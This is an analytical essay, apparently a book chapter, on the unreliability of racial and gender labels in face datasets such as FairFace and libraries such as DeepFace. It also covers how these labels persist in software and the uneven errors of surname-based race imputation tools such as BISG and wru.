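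The individual votes of FairFace's workers are not public, so this formula cannot be applied to them, but a later project used nearly the same categories. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) had three workers label each person in a sample of web images, using FairFace's seven races plus "Other" and an option for "unsure". All three workers agreed for 50.9 percent of the people, and at least two agreed for 90.1 percent. A majority vote could therefore label nine out of ten people, but more than two-fifths of those labels would have the support of only two of the three workers.

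In these figures, about 64 percent of worker pairs gave matching labels. The published kappa was only 0.41, which implies that about 39 percent of pairs would have matched by chance. Chance agreement was high because most of the people in the sample were labeled White. For gender, kappa was 0.89.

Annotators agreed less on skin color than on race. When Garcia and colleagues asked for one of six skin types, kappa was 0.24, though it rose to 0.59 when they merged the types into lighter and darker. This weakens the case that skin type is a more objective label than race, at least when people judge it from ordinary photographs. Unlike Kärkkäinen and Joo, Garcia and colleagues released the individual votes, along with survey answers about the annotators.

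*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* reports that two people who labeled 648 images by race had a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters, of 0.654. They disagreed most over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who was East Asian or Southeast Asian. The researchers note that their figure is higher than in other studies because they had picked the images according to the labels a classifier had given them.

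That classifier had learned only from images to which three AI models all assigned the same race, a stricter version of FairFace's vote. It agreed with the human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.638. This is a respectable result, but the annotators disagreed with each other too often to provide a strong standard.

Agreement was higher still in *SynPAIN* (2025), a dataset of computer-generated faces with and without expressions of pain, where two annotators reached a kappa of 0.92 for race. An image generator asked for a face of a given race will probably produce a fairly typical one, which would make it easier to label. The three studies used different people and categories, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that agreement depends heavily on which faces the annotators see.

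The Latino label is hard for models to assign, as it is for people. In Kärkkäinen and Joo's tests on new photographs, FairFace's own model matched the crowd workers' race label for 92.8 percent of White faces, 74.2 percent of Middle Eastern faces and 24.7 percent of Latino faces.

More training data didn't help with the Latino faces. A model trained on only 9,000 FairFace images matched 28.1 percent of the Latino labels, slightly more than the model trained on the full dataset. For Middle Eastern faces, the larger training set raised the figure from 54.4 to 74.2 percent. The Latino result would make sense if workers applied that label inconsistently, because more images would not give the model a consistent rule to learn.

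### Where the annotators come from

The same face can also get different labels in different countries. In *What is socially constructed about race?*, Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026) showed 80 students in Japan, Sweden and the United States 24 photographs of people who had reported their own race as Asian, Black, Latino or White. The students could choose from these four categories, plus Middle Eastern and Mixed.

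| Self-reported race | Japan | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 87% | 93% | 92% |
| Black | 55% | 78% | 81% |
| Latino | 33% | 47% | 52% |
| White | 96% | 97% | 93% |

The table shows how often the students' answers matched the person's own. Students in Japan called Black faces Latino 22.5 percent of the time, and students in Sweden called Latino faces Middle Eastern 42.1 percent of the time. Students may have been choosing the minority they knew best. The researchers point out that Brazilians are one of Japan's largest ethnic minorities, and that people of Middle Eastern or North African origin make up about 8 percent of Sweden's population.

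These figures are rough. The study included only 22 students from Japan and 21 from the United States, and the published shares for Latino faces in Sweden add up to slightly more than 100 percent. The two extra options also guaranteed some mismatches, since nobody in the photographs had identified as Middle Eastern or Mixed. On the other hand, the researchers had left out faces that earlier raters found untypical of their group, so ordinary snapshots would probably have caused more disagreement.

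A majority vote can't correct for this kind of difference. If all three workers live in Sweden, they may well agree that a Mexican man is Middle Eastern, and the label will look as reliable as any other. Kärkkäinen and Joo don't describe the backgrounds of FairFace's workers. Of the 84 workers whom Garcia and colleagues surveyed, 73.8 percent were from the United States and 20.2 percent from India. The researchers suspect that these similar backgrounds raised the agreement on race.

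### Comparing four datasets

If annotators differ this much, the same category name may cover different people in different datasets. Khan and Fu tested this by training a separate classifier on each of four datasets intended for fairness research and comparing the classifiers' predictions for the same faces. They reasoned that a classifier learns the labelling patterns in its training data, so disagreement between classifiers can reveal disagreement between datasets.

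The four datasets were FairFace, BFW (Balanced Faces in the Wild), RFW (Racial Faces in the Wild) and LAOFIW, a smaller collection of about 10,000 faces. BFW has 20,000 faces but only 800 people. All four have categories for White, Black, Asian and South Asian people, once FairFace's East and Southeast Asians are merged. The comparison had no category for FairFace's Latino and Middle Eastern faces, so it left out some of the labels that people find hardest to apply.

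Khan and Fu trained each classifier on 80 percent of its dataset and kept the rest for testing. They cropped and aligned all the faces the same way to reduce the effect of differences in framing. The table shows each classifier's accuracy, measured against the labels of the dataset it was tested on.

| Classifier trained on | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
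| BFW | 0.903 | 0.641 | 0.714 | 0.811 | 0.722 |
| FairFace | 0.779 | 0.857 | 0.782 | 0.870 | 0.810 |
| LAOFIW | 0.830 | 0.644 | 0.809 | 0.820 | 0.765 |
| RFW | 0.895 | 0.748 | 0.781 | 0.930 | 0.808 |

All of the classifiers did far better than guessing among four categories, so the datasets have a lot in common. BFW's classifier lost the most accuracy on other datasets, which isn't surprising given that it was trained on only 800 people. FairFace's classifier lost relatively little, and it did slightly better on RFW than on FairFace itself. FairFace's faces were the hardest for the other three classifiers, perhaps because they come from ordinary snapshots, some of them very small.

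Khan and Fu didn't include UTKFace, but Kärkkäinen and Joo had compared it with FairFace using four races the datasets shared. A model trained on UTKFace gave the expected race for 83.9 percent of UTKFace's non-White faces but 69.3 percent of FairFace's, so, as with BFW, good results on the dataset's own faces were a poor guide to results on FairFace. The model trained on FairFace gave the expected race for 80.1 percent of UTKFace's non-White faces, again doing better than on its own dataset.

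A drop in accuracy can have two causes. The annotators of two datasets may have followed conflicting rules, so that one group would label a face Asian and the other would label the same face Indian. Or the rules may be the same, but the classifier mislabels a face because its training data contained no similar ones.

To separate these explanations, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts with no overlap and trained a classifier on each part. They then had the three classifiers label the other datasets and calculated how well the classifiers agreed. If a shortage of examples were the main problem, these classifiers should have disagreed more than the ones trained on whole datasets, since each was trained on only a third as many faces.

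Classifiers trained on parts of a single dataset mostly agreed with each other more than the four classifiers trained on different whole datasets did. On FairFace's images, for example, the average kappa was 0.596 for the single-dataset classifiers and 0.549 for the original four. On BFW's images the figures were 0.716 and 0.673. Only the classifiers trained on parts of LAOFIW agreed less than the original four. Khan and Fu conclude that most of the disagreement comes from conflicting rules for assigning race.

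The experiment makes it unlikely that small samples explain the disagreement, but it can't rule out gaps that all parts of a dataset share. If BFW contains no Ethiopians, none of its three parts do, and classifiers trained on them might all make the same mistake about Ethiopian faces. They would agree with each other and disagree with FairFace's classifier, even if the annotators of both datasets had the same idea of who is Black. The parts of a dataset also contain the same kinds of photographs, with similar lighting and quality, which could have the same effect.

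The disagreements weren't spread evenly over people. BFW and RFW have several pictures of each person, so Khan and Fu could check whether the classifiers disagreed about occasional bad photographs or about particular individuals. For someone with 25 photographs, the four classifiers make 100 predictions. If 90 of those predictions are White, the person scores 0.9 on what they call label homogeneity. Every race included people with very high scores and others with low ones, so some individuals repeatedly got conflicting labels across their pictures.

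### Whether high agreement is a good sign

Khan and Fu also calculated kappa for each race separately. Averaged over the four datasets, it was 0.78 for faces labeled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White. The lowest score for any race in any dataset was 0.44, for White faces in FairFace.

These scores need some caution, because kappa, as usually calculated, can be near zero despite very high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. If 95 percent of the answers for a group of faces are "Black", two classifiers would match on about 90 percent of the faces by chance. Khan and Fu's scores are high enough to suggest that they estimated chance agreement another way, but they don't explain how. The order of the categories is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

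Khan and Fu suspect that "Black" is the most stereotyped category rather than the best defined, and that all four datasets contain a narrow range of Black faces. To test this, they collected photographs of people from eight ethnic groups, two from each region associated with a race, choosing pairs that live far apart. The pictures came from lists of public figures, ethnic festivals and travel photographers. They then had the original four classifiers label the photographs.

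| Ethnic group | Faces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

In each region, the classifiers agreed much more about one group than about the other. They nearly always agreed about Gambians but often disagreed about Ethiopians, although both groups are African. Khan and Fu suggest this is because most people of African descent in the United States have roots in West or Central Africa, so datasets that rely on American pictures may contain few East Africans. Among people labeled White, the classifiers were most likely to agree about those who were blond.

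The samples are very small and not random. Several faces from one festival or photographer could easily resemble each other more than they resemble the ethnic group as a whole. With around 30 faces per group, the difference between Sardinians and Filipinos isn't meaningful. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between Koreans and Balochis, who live mainly in Pakistan and Iran. Still, eight groups are too few to establish how common the pattern is.

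Using classifiers in place of annotators is a bigger problem. The classifiers saw only cropped faces, while annotators may have seen clothes and surroundings, or may even have recognized the person. *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), which adds labels for ethnicity and sex to an older dataset, includes two pictures of Barack Obama in which lighting makes his skin look different, and cites this as a reason to label ethnicity instead of skin tone. But an annotator who recognizes Obama already knows how he is usually described, while a classifier trained on that label has only his face to go on. Khan and Fu acknowledge that annotators use such context, but argue that classifiers can learn useful rules despite the noise it adds to the labels.

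The studies of human annotators give the stereotype explanation some support. In the experiment by Osanami Törngren and colleagues, students in all three countries almost always recognized White faces as White, whereas White was the least consistent category for Khan and Fu's classifiers. The choice of faces could explain the difference, because the students saw White faces that earlier raters had found highly typical, while the datasets' White category covers everyone from Icelanders to Sardinians. If so, a high kappa may mainly show that a dataset contains few people near the edge of a category.

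Another possible explanation for the high agreement about Black faces is the American "one-drop rule", which counted anyone with any Black ancestry as Black. Osanami Törngren and colleagues note that it helped make the category relatively stable in the United States. Annotators who grew up with that convention might agree about a wide range of faces without sharing a narrow stereotype. This explanation fits less well with the classifiers' difficulty classifying Ethiopians, unless the datasets had too few of them.

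In a more direct test, annotators from several countries would label a larger set of Ethiopian, Gambian, Sardinian and Balochi faces, without first removing the atypical ones. If people agreed about the Ethiopians but the classifiers did not, the main problem would be the limited range of training pictures. If people also disagreed, collecting more pictures would not fix the labels.

Either result would matter for datasets promoted as racially balanced. A dataset can have equal numbers of Black, White, Asian and Indian faces and still include hardly any Ethiopians or Balochis. Someone who tests a face recognition system on it would learn very little about how well the system works for these two groups.

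## How a dataset's labels become a library's outputs

Many programmers have installed DeepFace, but few ever open the FairFace label files on which Sefik Ilkin Serengil trained its race classifier. He published the work as a tutorial with code, so readers can trace the labels from the dataset to the library's output.

### How Serengil built the race model

In *Race and Ethnicity Prediction in Keras*, Serengil starts with the two public datasets he had found, FairFace and UTKFace. He first merged FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian labels into a single "Asian" label, using four lines of code. He writes that merging them "would be better" but doesn't explain why.

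The merger undid part of FairFace's balance. If the seven groups were equal in size, "Asian" would now have about 29 percent of the training images and every other group about 14 percent. A classifier also learns how common each label is, so it tends to favor the larger group when a face is unclear. Serengil's code doesn't correct for this imbalance.

He then tried adding UTKFace. Accuracy rose from 68 to 72 percent, but UTKFace has no separate labels for Latino and Middle Eastern faces, so he had to relabel those faces in FairFace as "Others". He concluded that UTKFace hadn't really helped, and trained his model on FairFace alone.

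I think he was right, because the merger alone could have produced the whole gain. Suppose a model tested on 1,000 faces labels 20 Latino people Middle Eastern and 20 Middle Eastern people Latino. Merging both groups into "Others" turns those 40 mistakes into correct answers, so accuracy rises by four percentage points although the model is no better. A developer who only wanted the higher score would have kept "Others", and DeepFace would now have five race labels.

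Serengil started with VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained to tell 2,622 people apart. He kept its early layers because they already detected facial patterns. He then replaced the 2,622 outputs with six and retrained only the last few layers.

The result matched FairFace's label for 68 percent of the 11,000 test faces and differed for about 3,500. He also tried it on the characters of the television comedy *Silicon Valley* and found the results "really satisfactory". Users of the library see the 68 percent figure only if they find the tutorial. The current *deepface* documentation gives an average error of 4.65 years for age and an accuracy of 97.44 percent for gender, but no figure for race.

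### From six scores to one race

The model's final layer gives each label a raw score, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares of a whole. If *z*ᵢ is the raw score for label *i*, its share is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the labels on the list. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 1. DeepFace reports them as percentages. A sample result in DeepFace's source code has 93.4 percent for White, 3.1 for Middle Eastern, 2.1 for Latino and the remaining 1.4 spread over the other three labels.

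Many faces are less clear than that. The table works through an invented one.

| Label | Raw score *z* | exp(*z*) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 1.5 | 4.48 | 27.2% |
| Latino | 1.4 | 4.06 | 24.6% |
| White | 1.3 | 3.67 | 22.2% |
| Indian | 0.9 | 2.46 | 14.9% |
| Asian | 0.2 | 1.22 | 7.4% |
| Black | −0.5 | 0.61 | 3.7% |

DeepFace also returns the label with the largest share, under the name "dominant_race". For this face the label is Middle Eastern, although nearly three-quarters of the total went to other labels. "Dominant" is a misleading word for a lead of 2.6 percentage points. A program that reads only this field can't distinguish this face from one that scored 99 percent. One such program is *deep face*, a short script on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. It prints the dominant race and ignores the percentages.

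If all six raw scores in the table were five points lower, the shares would be the same, because the factor exp(−5) would cancel out. The shares therefore show only how the labels compare with each other, and a face can't get a low share for all of them. A Samoan man might get 90 percent for Asian if he resembles the Filipinos and Indonesians in FairFace.

A programmer can set a threshold so that the program names no race if the largest share is below, say, 60 percent. That would withhold a label from the invented face in the table but not from the Samoan man, and it would also discard some correct answers.

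Keeping only the category with the largest share for each face can also leave a group out of a count. Suppose a model gives each of 100 faces 40 percent for White and 30 percent for Latino. Counting the dominant labels gives 100 White people and no Latinos, while adding up the shares gives 40 White people and 30 Latinos.

TimmaJ's *Age, Gender and Race Prediction from Faces* describes a newer classifier, from 2026, that may have had a similar problem. Human annotators labeled 10.6 percent of the people in a set of advertisements Hispanic, but the classifier gave that label to only 0.65 percent. Correcting for how often the classifier confuses each pair of groups, as the paper proposes, raises the figure to 2.6 percent, which is still far too low. The inconsistent Latino labels in the training data are probably also part of the problem.

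### Why labels can be merged but not split

Anyone can convert FairFace's seven labels to a shorter list. The table shows which category each label maps to in DeepFace, in UTKFace and in a four-group version in TimmaJ's software that is meant to match a US census grouping.

| FairFace | DeepFace | UTKFace | TimmaJ's four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | White | White |
| Black | Black | Black | Black |
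| East Asian | Asian | Asian | Asian |
| Southeast Asian | Asian | Asian | Asian |
| Indian | Indian | Indian | Asian |
| Middle Eastern | Middle Eastern | Others | White |
| Latino | Latino | Others | Hispanic |

The more specific groups within "Others" can't be recovered from the labels alone. A thousand faces with that label could be 900 Latinos and 100 Middle Eastern people, or the reverse. To find out, someone would have to look at the photographs again or run another classifier on them. The faces in UTKFace can't even be sorted into TimmaJ's four groups using their labels, because some of the people in "Others" would have to go to White and some to Hispanic.

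The conversion from seven labels to five is also imperfect. A Samoan woman labeled Southeast Asian in FairFace becomes "Asian" in the shorter list, but UTKFace's annotator could have put her under "Others".

Like Serengil, TimmaJ wanted to train on both FairFace and UTKFace. Serengil's experiment had reduced FairFace's labels to fit UTKFace. TimmaJ instead kept all seven labels and used only the UTKFace images labeled White, Black or Indian. The documentation gives no reason, but those are the three UTKFace labels that each match a single FairFace label. An "Asian" face in UTKFace could be East Asian or Southeast Asian, and the file name doesn't specify which.

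The result can also depend on whether labels are merged before or after the top one is chosen. A seven-label model might score a face at 30 percent White, 25 percent East Asian and 25 percent Southeast Asian, with the remaining 20 percent split among the other four labels. A programmer who picks the highest score and then merges the Asian labels gets White, while one who adds the two Asian scores first gets Asian, at 50 percent. Both could truthfully report using FairFace's model with a merged Asian category.

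TimmaJ's software returns both the seven-label answer and the four-group one, and TimmaJ tells users they can ignore or redefine the grouping. This is better than merging the labels before training, as Serengil did for DeepFace. DeepFace can't return the finer labels, so a user who wants to compare Filipinos with Koreans needs a different model.

### Where else the list turns up

Kärkkäinen and Joo published the most direct alternative, a pair of race models. One uses FairFace's seven labels, and the other uses only White, Black, Asian and Indian, so it has to classify Mexicans and Iranians as one of those four. TimmaJ's four groups include Hispanic, and Indians are counted as Asian, so two four-race classifiers can have quite different categories.

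Companies have used the seven groups too. Clarifai, which sells image recognition, announced in *New Demographics Workflow for Age, Race and Gender Classification* (2020) that it had rebuilt its race model around a new dataset with seven groups. These match FairFace's, except that one appears as "Southern Eastern", presumably a slip for Southeast Asian. The announcement doesn't name FairFace, but its nine age bands are also identical, including the unusual 3–9, so FairFace is very likely the source.

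Other developers package the list for particular uses. UniFace's *Attributes* documents a Python library that includes a FairFace model with all seven labels. Anzhc's *Race Classification YOLOv8/11* offers small, fast models for tagging images, also with seven labels. The smallest reaches 71.7 percent accuracy and the largest, a much bigger network, only 73.5 percent, as one would expect if inconsistent labels were limiting accuracy. Anzhc keeps the dataset's class names but credits it to "Microsoft researchers", although Kärkkäinen and Joo were at UCLA.

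Other developers have copied DeepFace. Kichkun's separate package, *race_model*, returns the same six labels and the same "dominant_race" field. In 2024, developers of a project for finding missing people copied DeepFace's source code and left the race list unchanged. Serengil had suggested using race prediction to search for missing children, but it isn't clear whether this project uses the race labels or only copied them with the rest of the code.

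The same 2024 code can give people race predictions they never asked for. DeepFace's "analyze" function predicts emotion, age, gender and race unless the programmer asks for fewer, so someone who wants only ages has to exclude race. Tools that other people built on DeepFace repeat this default. RunComfy's *Deepface Analyze* describes an add-on for the image-generation program ComfyUI that runs all four analyses by default, and *deepface api*, a program that lets other software send photographs to DeepFace, includes race unless the caller excludes it.

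In the face recognition library from Idiap, a Swiss research institute, the file *demographics.py* uses letter codes that students assigned to another dataset between 2018 and 2020. The codes apparently come from the FBI's specification for exchanging biometric records. "I" covers both American Indians and Asian Indians, and "W" covers Mexicans, Puerto Ricans and Cubans along with Caucasians. Grouping American Indians with Asian Indians is hard to defend by appearance or ancestry, and the shared word "Indian" may be the only reason for it. The list does have a code for people "of indeterminable race", which neither DeepFace nor FairFace offers.

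### Two genders under several names

The face libraries' labels vary more for race than for gender, and nearly all the libraries have two gender outputs. DeepFace returns "Man" or "Woman", while Kärkkäinen and Joo use "Male" and "Female". Clarifai uses "Masculine" and "Feminine" under the heading "Gender Appearance", which at least makes clear that the model classifies appearance. TimmaJ lists the binary output as a limitation and says it was inherited from the training data.

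With two labels, the softmax shares add up to 1, so if the share for "Woman" is *p*, the share for "Man" is 1 − *p*. The library outputs the label with the larger share, even if that share is only 50.1 percent. Someone who is neither a woman nor a man still gets one of these labels. A share near 50 percent doesn't identify them either, because a blurry photograph of a man could produce the same result.

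The number codes are less consistent than the words. UniFace uses 0 for female and 1 for male, while UTKFace does the reverse. A programmer who tested UniFace against UTKFace's file names without converting the codes would conclude that a very accurate model was almost always wrong. UniFace also calls the number "gender" and the corresponding word "sex", as if they meant the same thing.

### What keeps the list in place

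By August 2026, *deepface* had about 15.4 million downloads, including 502,000 in the previous 30 days. Downloads can outnumber users because automated tests can download the same package repeatedly. Even so, changing its race labels would affect a lot of other people's software.

Some changes are technically trivial. A maintainer could rename a category by editing one word, because the names of the races are in a list in the code, not in the model's weights. The code matches the names to the model's outputs by position. In Serengil's tutorial, the outputs follow the order in which the races first appear in FairFace's file. Someone who loaded the weights with the names in a different order would get the wrong race for nearly everyone and would see no error message.

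Adding a category takes more work. Renaming "Others" to "Pacific Islander" would not make a model recognize Pacific Islanders. The final layer in the tutorial combines 4,096 values into each output, so six labels need 24,582 stored numbers, including one constant per label. A seventh label needs another 4,097, and only training the model on examples can give them sensible values.

A new category needs labelled examples. Having three workers relabel all 108,501 images in FairFace would take more than 325,000 judgements, not counting any second rounds. If the new category were Pacific Islander, most of that effort would be wasted, because FairFace contains so few Pacific Islanders. Someone would first have to find more photographs of them.

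This can't explain DeepFace's merged Asian category, though, because FairFace's files already distinguish East Asians from Southeast Asians. Serengil could delete the four lines that merge them, change the number of outputs to seven and retrain the model.

A maintainer who changed DeepFace's labels would have to consider other people's code. For example, a researcher's script might count the faces for which "dominant_race" equals "asian". If DeepFace started returning "east asian" and "southeast asian" instead, the script would keep running but count no Asian faces. This is worse than a crash because the researcher might not notice the error.

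Researchers also want new results to be comparable with old ones. A sociologist who used DeepFace on photographs from 2021 will want the same six labels for photographs from 2026, even if a better list is available. When lists differ, researchers usually have to compare results using the coarsest one. TimmaJ tested several models on 2,000 advertising images that annotators had labeled with four racial categories, so the models' finer labels had to be merged before scoring. On the real photographs among these images, TimmaJ's model was right 80.5 percent of the time and DeepFace 66.6 percent, but better accuracy alone evidently doesn't persuade everyone to switch.

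Old versions would stay in use in any case. Over three months in 2026, the newest version of *deepface* made up only 28.2 percent of downloads. Many developers specify an older version so that an update can't break their projects. Some libraries also verify model files. UniFace compares each download with a stored digital fingerprint, which protects against tampering but also prevents anyone from quietly substituting a model with different categories.

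### What it would take to change it

Serengil has made disruptive changes elsewhere in DeepFace. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of deepface* lists dozens of changes between versions 0.0.85 and 0.0.95. He redefined which eye counts as the left and moved the library's web service to a different port because the old one clashed with AirDrop on MacBooks. None of the changes affects the race labels. Later in 2026 he replaced the software that runs the models by default, and the documentation still lists the same six races.

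Even the format of the results has changed. The Hugging Face script that prints the dominant race expects a single result for each photograph, but newer versions of "analyze" return a list with one result for each face, so the script would fail with those versions. Compatibility clearly doesn't rule out changes. I suspect the race labels have lasted partly because they never cause an obvious failure like a blocked port, which users complain about within hours. When the library labels a Samoan man Asian, the result looks ordinary.

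DeepFace already has a way to introduce a new model without breaking old code. For recognizing people, its documentation lists eleven models that programmers can choose by name, with VGG-Face as the default. The "analyze" function has no such choice for race. Serengil could add one, keep the six-label model as the default for a few years, and offer a seven-label model as an option. He would need to publish the new weights under a separate name and explain how the two sets of labels correspond. He should probably also define the categories, since FairFace doesn't.

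In 2020, Clarifai replaced its fixed set of categories with another, FairFace's list. It adopted the new dataset, split age, race and gender into separate models, and warned customers that "the calls and taxonomy are different". Customers who wanted the new labels had to change how they sent requests and rewrite the code that read the responses.

A company that runs models on its own servers can also withdraw an output for everyone, as Microsoft did with gender in its Azure face service. Serengil can't do that with DeepFace, because the six-label model is already on other people's computers and will keep working there whatever he releases next.

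## Race codes in name-based tools and fairness toolkits

Researchers often have files of voters, patients or borrowers that contain names and addresses but not race. To fill the gap, many use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and place of residence to estimate the probability that they belong to each group on a short list.

### How BISG works

The surname part comes from a census table that gives, for each common surname, the share of people in each group. In the 2020 census, 91 percent of people named Garcia identified as Hispanic, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026). BISG then adjusts these shares for location. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes the two terms that it multiplies for each group *r*, given a surname *s* and a place *g*:

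P(*r* | *s*, *g*) ∝ P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*).

The first term is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. The second is the share of the group's entire population that lives in that place. The symbol ∝ means that the products still need scaling so that they add up to 1.

Take an invented surname and an invented place.

| Group | Surname share | Location weight | Product | Probability |
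|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Black | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Hispanic | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.19 |

Based on the surname alone, this person is most likely Black, but adding the address makes White the most likely group. The Hispanic weight of 3 means that a larger share of the country's Hispanic population lives there than of its White population. White residents would still outnumber Hispanic ones by about two to one, because the country has roughly three times as many White people as Hispanic people.

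Multiplying the terms like this is valid only if surname and place are unrelated within each group. Asian Americans would have to be equally likely to have the name Nguyen in every town, but the name is more common among those in Westminster, California, which has a large Vietnamese community. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) proposes adding data from voter files, which show how common each surname is in each place.

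The size of the "place" also matters. The introduction to *wru*, a widely used R package for BISG, includes an example voter named Johnson who lives in Manhattan.

| Location used | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 34% |
| His census tract | 83% | 6% |
| All of New York City | 29% | 58% |

A census tract is a small area, usually with a few thousand residents. When the programmer replaces Johnson's tract with the whole city, Johnson's most likely race changes from White to Black.

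### Where the groups come from

Khanna, Bertelsen and colleagues' *Package 'wru'* (2026), the manual for the current version, lists five output groups: White, Black, Hispanic/Latino, Asian/Pacific Islander and Other/Mixed. The list still groups Pacific Islanders with Asians, nearly thirty years after the federal standard separated them. It has no separate label for American Indians or for Middle Eastern people, whom the 2020 census counted as White.

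Other packages can inherit this list. eiCompare, a package for analyzing racial voting patterns, has a function called *wru predict race wrapper* that passes a voter file to wru and collects the probabilities. Users of this function get wru's five groups even if they have not read wru's manual.

Another R package, *predictrace*, also starts from census surnames but has six labels: American Indian, Asian, Black, Hispanic, White, and two or more races. A Cherokee man can therefore get a correct label from predictrace but not from wru. However, software that has the right label may still not apply it to the right people. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of datasets that had filled in race by various methods, including imputation. The datasets misclassified more than 80 percent of the people who called themselves American Indian or Alaska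 Native.

The tables also leave out rare names. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) covers 156,621 last names that each occurred at least 100 times. About 10 percent of US voters have a surname that isn't on the list, according to a newer introduction to *wru*. Standard BISG gives all of these surnames the same probabilities, an average over the names it could match. Khanna and colleagues made this the default, and the output identifies the unmatched names only if the programmer asks. Someone who accepts the defaults can't tell a prediction based on "Garcia" from one based on no information about the name.

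wru now has an optional model that estimates probabilities for a rare surname from its resemblance to listed ones. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, go further and replace the census name tables with lists of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. They tested the method on groups that the current tables don't separate, including Chinese and Japanese people in the 1900 census and religious sects in Lebanon. With this method researchers can choose their own groups, though they still have to decide on them before writing the lists.

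### Who gets the wrong label

Researchers can often test name-based tools against self-reported race because some US states ask voters for it, which gives these tools an advantage over face classifiers. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on a rival method, reports that the group BISG rates most likely is correct for about 85 percent of people in Florida voter data. However, the errors are very uneven.

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, surveyed 19,924 scholars who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication. They compared the scholars' self-reported race and gender with the output of four race tools and four gender tools. The best race tool, predictrace, had an error rate of 14 percent. It mislabeled fewer than 10 percent of White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese scholars, but between 55 and 80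 percent of Black, Filipino, and Middle Eastern or North African scholars. The scoring was generous, counting partly correct answers as correct.

The high error rates for these groups probably have different causes. predictrace has no Middle Eastern label. It has a Black label, but Black and White Americans share many surnames, which Lockhart and colleagues trace to slavery. Filipinos often have Spanish surnames, so a tool that uses only names can easily misclassify them as Hispanic. Adding a Middle Eastern category would fix the first problem, but no new category would help a program distinguish Black and White people who share a surname such as Johnson.

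Adding an address helps with shared surnames but makes the errors depend on where people live. In segregated cities, a Black person named Johnson in a mostly Black neighborhood will usually get the right label, while one in a mostly White suburb may not. Lockhart and colleagues cite research showing that errors in inferred race are strongly related to income and education, especially when the method uses location. This is a serious problem for a study of racial differences in income, because the Black people it mislabels as White may well be richer than those it labels correctly.

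The most popular gender tool in the survey, genderize.io, had an overall error rate of only 4.6 percent, but it misclassified women 3.5 times as often as men. It also misclassified every non-binary scholar because it has no label for them. Its error rate was 43 percent for Chinese women and 13 percent for Chinese men, partly because different Chinese names can have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet. For example, 张伟 is masculine and 张薇 is feminine, but both become "Zhang Wei", and more training data can't recover the difference.

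A single correction for each race wouldn't work either. Parents' education was related to the error rate in opposite directions for Black and Indian scholars, although Lockhart and colleagues describe those directions differently in their results and their discussion. Whichever description is right, a study that adjusted every Black scholar's data by the same factor could still get comparisons between social classes wrong.

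### Married women's surnames

*Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, November 2026) reports a much larger test, which found a pattern that overall accuracy figures had hidden. Dasanaike used the records of more than 38 million voters in six southern states that record self-reported race to test a version of BISG that also uses first names.

| Self-reported race | Women labeled correctly | Men labeled correctly |
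|---|---|---|
| White | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| Black | 77.8% | 76.0% |
| Hispanic | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| Asian | 55.2% | 64.8% |

Many American women take their husband's surname, so a Korean American woman who marries a Mr. Miller gets a surname that suggests she is White. To test this explanation, Dasanaike paired men and women of similar age at the same address and looked for women who shared their partner's surname. He then used old voter files from North Carolina to find the women's earlier surnames. Among Hispanic women living with a man of another race, the current surname gave the right label for 10.9 percent and the earlier one for 50.6 percent. For Asian women the figures were 13.5 and 40.1 percent. When the partner was of the same race, the earlier surname did no better than the current one.

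This is strong evidence that the surname causes many of the errors, because it compares the same women under two names. But the surname doesn't explain the whole difference between the sexes. Leaving out women with the surname of a partner of another race reduced the accuracy gap among Asian voters from 9.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

### One label or several probabilities

BISG returns probabilities, but many researchers keep only the most likely group. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* did this for borrowers in credit records and cited a "concordance statistic" of 0.93 for Black borrowers in support of the method. This means that in a random pair of one Black and one non-Black borrower, the Black borrower will have the higher probability of being Black 93 percent of the time. The score is good for ranking people, but it doesn't measure the share of Black borrowers who get the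 right label.

Keeping one label per person tends to make groups look more alike. Chasalow and colleagues prove this for two groups in one place, assuming that the outcome is unrelated to people's names once their race and location are known. Suppose that 30 percent of White people and 40 percent of Black people have medical debt, a gap of 10 points. If 20 percent of the people labeled Black are White, and 10 percent of those labeled White are Black, the measured gap is

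10 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 7 points.

The result holds even if every probability is exactly right, because the error comes from discarding the probabilities. Discarding them also distorts simple counts. When Chasalow and colleagues assigned each Florida voter their most likely race, the White share of the electorate came out 5.8 percentage points too high and the Black share 2.2 points too low. Averaging the probabilities instead reduced these errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points, both undercounts. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (2021), a study of scientific authors, found that assigning a label only when its probability is high still undercounts Black authors.

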